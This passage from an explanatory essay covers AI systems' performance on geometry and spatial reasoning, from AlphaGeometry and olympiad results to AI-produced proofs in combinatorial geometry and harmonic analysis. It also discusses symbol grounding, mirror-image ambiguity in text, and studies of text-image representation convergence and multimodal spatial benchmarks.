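According to Scientific American, the new version could reason by moving objects around the plane, such as sliding a point along a line to change a triangle's height. This ability came from adding statements about moving points to the formal language, although the description sounds like the imagined motion that mathematicians report. For example, the system could now state that when X travels around a circle, Y stays on a fixed line. It still couldn't handle inequalities or non-linear equations.

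AlphaGeometry uses a kind of figure, a list of numerical coordinates for the points that is kept outside the language model. Its engine uses the coordinates to check co-exact facts, such as which side of a line a point is on. Euclid's readers took the same facts from his drawings.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, but people first had to translate the problem into formal language (Google DeepMind, 2024).

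### Is suggesting a point like having an intuition?

*The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) calls proposing new points, lines or circles "the creative act" in these proofs. The comparison with human intuition is reasonable in one respect, because the language model proposes N without deriving that N will help.

Yet the language model can make good suggestions without any sense of how the figure looks. It might have learned that problems mentioning a midpoint and a right angle often need a second midpoint, which is a pattern in strings of symbols. It can also make far more wrong suggestions than a person can. The engine derives only what follows, so a useless point wastes only computing time, while a contestant with four and a half hours for three problems can try only a few constructions.

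Some of these problems can be solved without suggestions. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) combined Wu's algebraic method with the kind of symbolic engine AlphaGeometry uses, and left out the language model. This system solved six more of the 30 problems than any earlier purely symbolic method, matching a typical silver medallist. The full AlphaGeometry system with Wu's method added solved one more problem than a typical gold medallist would.

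The language model therefore has the same role in AlphaGeometry as intuition has in a contestant's search for a proof, but this doesn't show that the model works the same way as intuition. To show that, researchers would have to test its activations, as they did with the Othello network.

Geometers also judge which theorems are worth proving. TongGeometry, a Chinese system that searches through possible constructions, both invents and solves problems. Three of its problems appeared in 2024 in a qualifying exam for the Chinese national team and a leading American olympiad, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026). This is good evidence that a system can find theorems experts consider interesting, though people chose which ones to use.

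### General models at the Olympiad

In 2025, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI reached the IMO's gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems (The Express Tribune, *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest*, 2025). Both failed on a problem about tiling a 2025 × 2025 grid, according to TBPN Digest (2025). It is a combinatorics problem, but it also involves fitting shapes together. Only six of the 630 students solved it completely.

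A general model can approach an olympiad geometry problem with a synthetic argument about angles and circles, as Euclid would, or with coordinates or complex numbers. The complex-number method treats each point (x, y) as x + iy, where i² = −1. Multiplying by i gives −y + ix, which is a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin. If a and b are consecutive corners of a square, going anticlockwise, the next corner is b + i(b − a), so the model can replace a rotation with a multiplication.

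Lemmata's essay described coordinates as the models' only real strength in geometry at the time. It called the method a "coordinate bash", the contestants' term, because the solver grinds through algebra to get the answer. A contest score doesn't show which method a model used, since a correct proof earns full marks whatever the method.

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that graders found Google's 2025 solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (quoted in Dawn). His comment covered all the problems Google had solved, not just geometry.

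The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO in July of that year. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* names the models as Celia and dots-note-3.0, and reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants had full marks. By then, the best systems could do as well as the best students on olympiad geometry.

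### Points one unit apart

Research problems allow more surprising methods. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each interior point has four neighbours at that distance. With spacing 1/5, it has twelve, because steps such as (3/5, 4/5) also have length 1 (3² + 4² = 5²). Finer grids of this kind can produce even more unit distances, and mathematicians long believed they were essentially the best possible.

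In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of unit distances grows as a higher power of n than the conjecture allowed. Its proof relied on number theory. The step (3/5, 4/5) corresponds to the complex number 3/5 + 4i/5, which has magnitude 1. The proof used much richer number systems to produce many more numbers of magnitude 1.

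Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom OpenAI consulted to verify the proof, calling it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". But the result may not be evidence of spatial thinking. Although the question is about points in a plane, the idea that settled it came from algebra, and Understanding AI titled its article *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*.

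### Waves that focus

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a model's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had stated in 1991. The conjecture limits how intense waves can be on average over a period of time. For example, a wave that starts as a thin spherical shell and travels inwards becomes very intense at the centre, but only for a moment.

A calculation in three dimensions shows the difference. Suppose a wave with frequency R has height 1 on a shell of radius 1 and thickness 1/R. Ignoring constant factors, the shell's volume is 1/R. At the centre, the wave fits into a ball of radius 1/R, which has volume 1/R³. The wave's energy is its height squared times the volume it fills. Since the energy doesn't change, the height at the centre must be R.

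If we measure intensity by the height cubed times the volume, it starts at 1/R and reaches R³ × 1/R³ = 1 at the centre, growing by a factor of R. When the shell is a distance s from the centre, its height is 1/s and its volume is s²/R, so the intensity has grown only by a factor of 1/s. Averaging 1/s over the shell's path to the centre gives about log R. For a frequency of 1,000, the intensity grows about 1,000-fold at the moment of focus but only about 7-fold on average.

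The conjecture implies that no other starting wave does much worse. In n dimensions, the critical power is 2n/(n − 1), which is 3 in three dimensions and 4 in the plane. At this power, a wave's average growth must be smaller than every fixed positive power of R.

### From waves to needles

The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In the plane, a disc of diameter 1 is one such set, but others have zero area. According to the Kakeya conjecture, such a set in n-dimensional space must have dimension n, even if its volume is zero. Roughly, this means covering it with balls of radius δ takes about 1/δⁿ balls, as many as for a solid region.

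Waves and needles are connected because a high-frequency wave can be split into narrow beams, each travelling along a thin tube in its own direction. If tubes in many directions overlapped too much, the beams could pile up and stay intense for too long. So a limit on how much waves can focus also limits how much the tubes can overlap.

Wang (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* that local smoothing implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which is about rebuilding a function from its frequencies. Bochner–Riesz implies the restriction conjecture, which is about waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface, and the restriction conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture.

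OpenAI's result settles the local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures in every dimension. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. *Rotating needles in space* (Tao, 2026) gives a non-technical account of the three-dimensional Kakeya proof.

### How the proof works

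Earlier researchers had mostly used induction on scales, a method that splits a wave into beams and follows how the beams overlap at larger and larger scales. Wang, who has also worked on the problem, explains that the model used a different method.

The proof starts by adding two variables for each coordinate of space and time, which makes 12 coordinates for three dimensions of space and one of time. The extra variables control a filter that lets through waves travelling in roughly the same direction. The proof then uses the filtered waves to build a table of quantities that obey a conservation law, so any decrease in one place must be a flow to somewhere else. One entry of the table, the density μ, measures the square of the filtered wave.

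The model then used a Monge–Ampère equation, which fixes the determinant of the matrix of a function's second derivatives. It used a version for quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers with three imaginary units. In n dimensions the determinant behaves like a product of n factors. A background function supplies one factor, and the other n − 1 give the solution a depth of about μ^(1/(n − 1)). Multiplying the depth by the density gives μ^(n/(n − 1)). In three dimensions this is μ^(3/2), and since μ is a squared height, the result is the height cubed, as in the shell example.

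Finally, the conservation law bounds this quantity at later times by its value at the start. In three dimensions the average growth is at most a constant times (log R)², close to the log R of the focusing shell.

Wang suggests that the method may succeed because it preserves information about how waves cancel. If two waves have heights 1 and −1 at some point, squaring the heights and then adding them gives 2, but adding them first gives 0. The density is the square of the sum, so it includes the cancellation. Induction on scales uses a chain of inequalities, each of which can lose some of this information.

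Geometry still matters to the argument. The corresponding estimate fails on some curved three-dimensional spaces for powers between 3 and 3⅓, so a proof has to use the flatness of ordinary space. According to Wang, flatness enters the proof through the formulas, because waves in flat space are exact exponentials and the equations still hold when the proof shifts them by imaginary amounts.

Other mathematicians have started to fit the proof into existing theory. *The Dirichlet problem for quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations on flat quaternionic quotients* (Ma and Zhu, 2026) proves a general theorem that includes one of the proof's crucial steps as a special case. Wang related the argument to a result of Denis Serre. The simplest case of that result is the isoperimetric inequality, which says that a ball encloses the most volume for a given surface area. ChatGPT and Claude helped Wang connect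 the proof with the beams familiar to specialists and add figures, so much of the geometrical explanation came after the proof.

### What a written proof reveals about the thinking behind it

爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) reported that the model produced its proof on 18 October and, the next day, a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model may have built on earlier work, since *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* (2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript on the three-dimensional case from 24 September.

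OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". A proof normally leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying a particular equation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI had released hundreds of other results on 6 October, but only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the system's architecture or training. OpenAI did publish a reasoning document for a problem in quantum computing, which Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, found "interesting but opaque".

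The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. He told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that two of OpenAI's solutions used it, on problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". This suggests that the model can reuse a geometrical idea in new settings, but the trick was already available to it in symbolic form in published papers.

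These results show that text alone can express solutions to very hard geometry problems. Since Lean accepted the local smoothing proof, no step of it depends on looking at a figure. But a symbolic proof can come from spatial thinking as well as from manipulating symbols throughout. Bernard Morin and many other geometers pictured or felt shapes and then wrote down equations. The finished text would look much the same either way.

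AlphaGeometry's language model was trained only on synthetic text, so its success is evidence that such training can teach useful constructions, at least when the model is paired with a symbolic engine and a numerical diagram. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its unreleased model was trained on. If the training data included images, even proof that the model pictured the tubes and waves would not show that it could have learned to do so from text.

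## What text leaves undetermined, and what a spatial or visual channel adds

A text-only model learns how words relate to each other. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that this can never teach it what the words refer to, while others reply that relations among words supply most of their meaning. Geometry is a useful test case because we can work out exactly which facts about a figure these relations determine and which they leave undetermined.

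### Learning a language from its own dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*. People can find meaning in a program's symbols even if the symbols mean nothing to the program. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's question of how a machine's symbols could have their own meanings, rather than ones "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. English dictionaries contain similar loops when they define "left" as the opposite of "right" and "right" as the opposite of "left".

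*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word links to the words that define it. Some definitions lead back to the words they define, so nobody can learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone, but someone who already knows a suitable set of words can learn the rest. For example, a reader who knows "left" and "opposite" can learn "right". According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad similarly proposed that the senses ground a basic set of symbols, which people combine to form the others.

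Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad aimed his argument only at AI that manipulates symbols by rules. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models, concluding that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains that they used "meaning" for the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

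In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk without trouble, but then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

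Language models can now give sensible answers to such questions, because people have written a lot about bears and sticks. This counts against the prediction that a system trained on text would fail in an unfamiliar emergency, but it doesn't refute the argument about meaning. On Bender and Koller's definition, a system could give perfect advice without connecting the word "stick" to any stick.

### What relations among words can settle

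Piantadosi and Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a concept's meaning consists in its relations to other concepts. This is plausible for much of mathematics. Nobody can point to a prime number, and people learn the concept from its relations to division and to other numbers.

An older argument suggests that relations settle very little. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Suppose we know only that there are three things and a relation that assigns the values 3, 4 and 5 to the three pairs. The things could be towns, with the relation being distance in kilometres. They could also be a cup, a shoe and a spoon, because we can define a relation that assigns 3 to the cup and shoe, 4 to the cup and spoon, and 5 to the shoe and spoon. We could do the same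 for any three things, so we learn only how many there are.

The same problem arises for the maps inside language models. If a model's activations for 1,000 cities match the layout of the real cities, they also match any other 1,000 things under some relation invented to fit.

In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), Anders Søgaard and his colleagues argue that Newman's objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation exists. They compared language models' word vectors with brain scans of people processing language and found strong similarities. They argue that the relation in the models is the same as the one in the brain, a remedy Newman himself had suggested.

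This reply also works for the maps of cities, because researchers compare the distances between activations with distances in kilometres and don't invent a relation to make them match. The activations are also causally linked to the cities, because writers tend to mention nearby cities together, whereas a cup and a shoe have no such connection to the activations. Harnad could still object that this link depends on the writers' senses, so the model's meanings remain parasitic on theirs.

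### Left and right

Even when we know that the relation is distance, a table of distances fits a figure and its mirror image equally well, so multidimensional scaling can produce a reflected map.

Suppose a triangle has corners at the origin, p = (2, 0) and q = (1, 3). Reflecting it from left to right moves p to (−2, 0) and q to (−1, 3). The dot product of p and q is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2 before the reflection and (−2) × (−1) + 0 × 3 = 2 after it. Dot products determine all the lengths and angles, so those stay the same. But the quantity p₁q₂ − p₂q₁ changes from 6 to −6. With the axes drawn in the usual way, it is positive when the turn from p to q is anticlockwise and negative when it is clockwise. This sign can't be calculated from the distances alone. It can be calculated from the coordinates, but a reader needs to know which way each axis points to tell which direction of turn it represents.

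Immanuel Kant discussed such pairs in 1768 and called them *incongruent counterparts*. A left hand and its mirror image have the same lengths and angles, but a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Kant concluded that the relations among an object's parts can't fully explain its shape, which must also depend on space as a whole. Shepard and Metzler's mismatched block figures were incongruent counterparts too.

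Martin Gardner turned this into a puzzle about communication in *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964). He called it the *Ozma problem*, after a project that had searched for radio signals from other stars. The task is to explain "left" to the inhabitants of a distant planet using only coded pulses, with no lopsided object that both sides can observe. Sending a picture row by row doesn't help, because the receivers might draw each row in the opposite direction.

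A message could define "left" by the result of a physics experiment. In an experiment that Chien-Shiung Wu led in 1956, cobalt nuclei lined up in a magnetic field gave off more electrons in one direction than in the other, which means that the laws of physics are not the same for left and right. The definition would work provided the receivers are made of matter and not antimatter. But they would have to carry out the experiment and look at the result, so they would be learning from more than the message.

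A text-only model can't learn which side the word "left" refers to. In a mirror image of our whole world, including its writers and its physical laws, the writers would produce exactly the same sentences as ours, but their word "left" would refer to what we call the right. No one could tell from the text alone, however much of it there was, which of the two worlds it came from.

However, text leaves open only one yes-or-no choice, which is which side to call "left". Text links "left" to west for someone facing north, to anticlockwise turns and to the side of the body the heart points towards, so connecting any one of these to the world would settle the others.

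### Does mathematics need what is missing?

Pure mathematics can mostly do without a spatial or visual channel to fix what its words refer to. Hilbert's axioms for geometry apply to tables, chairs and beer mugs if those stand in the right relations, and Euclid's theorems remain true in a mirror image because reflection preserves every length and angle. Even theorems about handedness don't depend on which side is called left. The trefoil knot, for example, has two mirror-image forms, and nobody can deform one into the other without cutting it. This would still be true if everyone swapped the names of the two forms.

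The right-hand rules in some formulas are conventions that people can reverse if they do so consistently. Physicists use one to find the direction of the magnetic field around a current, and another to find the force that this field exerts on a moving charge. Someone who used the left hand for both would predict the same force, because the two sign changes cancel.

Newman's objection also matters less in mathematics, where people often want a result to cover everything with a given structure. Group theory applies to months, chords and rotations of a sphere because it doesn't specify what a group's elements are. But the description of the structure still has to be complete enough. Euclid's postulates, for example, also fit a plane with gaps where his circles should meet.

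Applied geometry requires connecting words such as "left" to actual sides. Without that connection, a robot can't turn a valve to the left, and a tutor can't mark the left-hand angle in a pupil's drawing. In pure mathematics, a more practical difficulty is that a complete description can still be hard to use, as Larkin and Simon pointed out. A spatial or visual channel could therefore help a model by connecting its words to the world or by making spatial reasoning easier.

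### Teaching a few directions and testing the rest

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how much text-only models could learn about the meaning of spatial words from a few labeled examples. Each example was a small grid of zeros containing a single 1, with a label for the position of the 1. The grid below is an example of "northeast".

```
0 0 1
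0 0 0
0 0 0
```

In one test, the model was given 20 labelled grids and had to label a new one. In a harder test, the examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name directions from the rest, such as south and west. Patel and Pavlick also tested colour names, representing each colour by its amounts of red, green and blue.

Models could have memorised the usual labels from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also changed the labels consistently. They turned the compass by 90°, 180° or 270°, swapped "left" with "right", and rotated the colours. In a third version, they scrambled the labels at random, which destroyed the relations among them. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct.

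| What GPT-3 had to name | Usual labels | Consistently changed | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions such as "left" and "top", in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% |
| Compass directions, in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% |
| Positions missing from the examples | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions missing from the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours missing from the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% |

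GPT-3 did about as well with consistently changed labels as with the usual ones, and much worse with scrambled ones, so it must have used relations it had learned from text, such as the opposition between north and south. The much smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing.

The marking was generous, because part of the right answer counted as correct ("south" would pass for "southwest"). Patel and Pavlick marked every column this way, so the generous marking can't explain the difference between them. GPT-3 may have succeeded with left and right swapped because it had learned from text that the two are opposites, but not which side each one refers to. It might also have known the usual meanings and followed the examples. Either way, the grids were text, so the experiment connected symbols only to other symbols, not to anything the model could see.

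### Text that prepares a model for images

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied what a language model's text training contributes once the model receives images. They carried out over 100 controlled experiments, most of them with models of 3 billion parameters, using the following steps:

1. Train a language model on a chosen mixture of text.
2. Connect it to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors, and train only the connection on a million captioned images.
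3. Train the combined system on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which include images.
4. Test it on 16 sets of questions about images.

Most of the comparisons varied only the text, so differences in the final scores show what each kind of text contributed. Models did best on questions about counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles when they were trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or text rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. Scores kept improving as the share of text involving reasoning rose to 75%. A small amount of text describing the visual world was also important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

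More reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy questions with all three vision encoders that Han and colleagues tried, but its effect on questions about recognising objects or reading text in images varied with the encoder. Removing perception practice from the third step also lowered scores on these perception questions more than on the others. Han and colleagues concluded that models acquire much of their visual reasoning ability from text, while perception depends more on the encoder and on training with images.

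The differences were often small, and every experiment used the same random seed, so some could be due to chance. Average scores for 30 mixtures of reasoning and visual text ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%. Han and colleagues also trained two larger models on a trillion tokens each. The one trained on more code, mathematics and academic text averaged 38.6%, and the other averaged 37.3%. Its largest gains, of 2.7 and 2.1 points, were in general perception and in reading text and charts. It gained only 0.7 and 0.3 points in the two categories that Han and colleagues associate with reasoning, which doesn't fit their account well.

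The ability that carries over may also not be specifically spatial. Learning to work through code may make a model better at following any argument with several steps, including one about a picture. Han and colleagues describe models learning to "hack" visual questions by answering from the wording alone, so a higher score doesn't always mean that a model is using the image better.

### Do text and image models converge?

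Han and colleagues see their results as support for the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, whether they learn from text or images. If it is true, enough text might give a model the same spatial representations as pictures would.

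Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's own caption, and counted how many of them belonged to the ten similar images. If three did, the image's score was 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have higher average scores.

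*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) gives other evidence of a shared structure. It describes a system that used a single linear map to feed a vision model's output into a language model. The language model could then caption images, though neither model had been trained further.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that vision and language models share only broad categories. With 1,024 images, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they measured how far text and image models agreed on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 images (chance was about 0.01) but fell to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored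 between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The score for text and images stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, so the broad agreement is real.

Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words and compared the rank order of the distances in language and vision models. More detailed captions improved the agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, when it was 51–58% as strong as the agreement between two vision models. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, it reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models on the same category. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language and vision models agree on categories and differ mainly on details.

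In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defended the hypothesis. They found that newer language models with more general knowledge still matched vision models better, provided the captions were clean and informative. The best scores were above 0.3, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But they also used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so their results concern the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. A language model's score on a test of mathematical word problems didn't significantly predict how well it matched vision models.

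Similar arrangements may also have little effect on what models do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement could be spurious correlation and calls for more attention to how systems use their representations in particular tasks. Murphy and Brostow (2026) took this approach in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increased its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from the directions in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, to those in the multimodal Qwen3-VL-2B.

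Murphy and Brostow took the difference between Llama's directions for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it, and added it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen then reported an elephant. The change took effect only in the part of the image where they had added it. They had not used either word to fit the rotation. Similar transfers worked both ways between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

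This is stronger evidence than similar neighbours, because a direction learned from text changed another model's description of its visual input. But Murphy and Brostow tested the identity of objects, not their positions or shapes. Geometry depends on details like those that distinguish two cars of the same make in different poses, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for such details.

### A place to keep positions and shapes

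Researchers can also add a spatial channel without images, as Magnan and Kozlowski did with their separate store of positions and outlines. To move or turn an object, the model predicts how much to add to the numbers stored for it.

In a harder test than the one with purely relative descriptions, the model answered 300 questions about scenes in which objects had moved up to three times. It got 71% right, but only 38% when Magnan and Kozlowski replaced the stored values with zeros and 36% when they used random values. When they substituted the exact correct values, it got 70%, so most of its mistakes must have come from reading the layout, not from losing track of it. The model was 98% accurate on questions about position but only 55% on those that required judging gaps and contact between outlines.

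The experiment also showed that words learned from text carry information about shape. Magnan and Kozlowski taught the model which of about 50 simple outlines suited each of 2,840 nouns, then asked for the shapes of 32 nouns they had left out, such as "croissant" and "umbrella". It chose the right basic outline for 74% of them. It couldn't produce a heart or a spoon, because none of the outlines was similar enough. The addition made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary English and handles only flat shapes.

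In *From Symbolic to Geometric*, Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a similar channel for real places. A separate encoder turns the location and outline of each road, building or region into a single vector, which their Spatial Language Model receives within a sentence as if it were a word. They also trained Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, on the same kinds of questions with coordinates written as text, and compared the two.

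The Spatial Language Model correctly classified relations between American states and counties, such as whether one contains another, 87.2% of the time. The trained version of Qwen scored 53.1%, and the best model working from written coordinates, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 68.8%. The Spatial Language Model's average error in estimating distances between points and roads in Beijing was about an eighth of Qwen's. It used 30 tokens of input for such a question, compared with about 1,080 for the written coordinates.

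This is much the same contrast as in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem. However, the language model may have contributed little to the geometry, because a small network that read the same vectors without any language model scored 97.3% on the relations between states and counties. The new channel also didn't help with everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from written coordinates, was better at estimating areas in Beijing and lengths in Los Angeles.

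### Image input alone is no cure

A visual channel doesn't guarantee that multimodal models reason well about space. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand Space?*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on MathSpatial-Bench, a set of 2,000 problems from school materials. A typical problem shows a solid from the front and the side and asks for the view from above. The diagrams are clean line drawings, so that models don't fail just because a scene is cluttered.

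GPT-5 got 58.5% right, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 48.5%. Most of the others scored below 27%. Students working without books averaged 96.3%.

Some of the low scores look suspicious and may be partly due to problems with the format or marking of the answers. GPT-4o and several other models scored 0% on the roughly 480 problems about calculating geometrical properties, while the much weaker Llama 3 8B scored 9.3%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't tell us how well current models would do. Still, they show that a model can accept images and fail at spatial problems that most students find easy.

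Lu and colleagues attributed 34.4% of the errors to gaps in the reasoning and 33% to breaking geometrical rules, such as those governing which edges are visible. Misinterpreting one of the views accounted for 12.6%, and missing or inventing parts of a figure for 10.5%. If this classification is right, most of the failures came from how the models used the information in the drawings. Training on 8,000 similar problems with worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score only from 17.8% to 22.1%.
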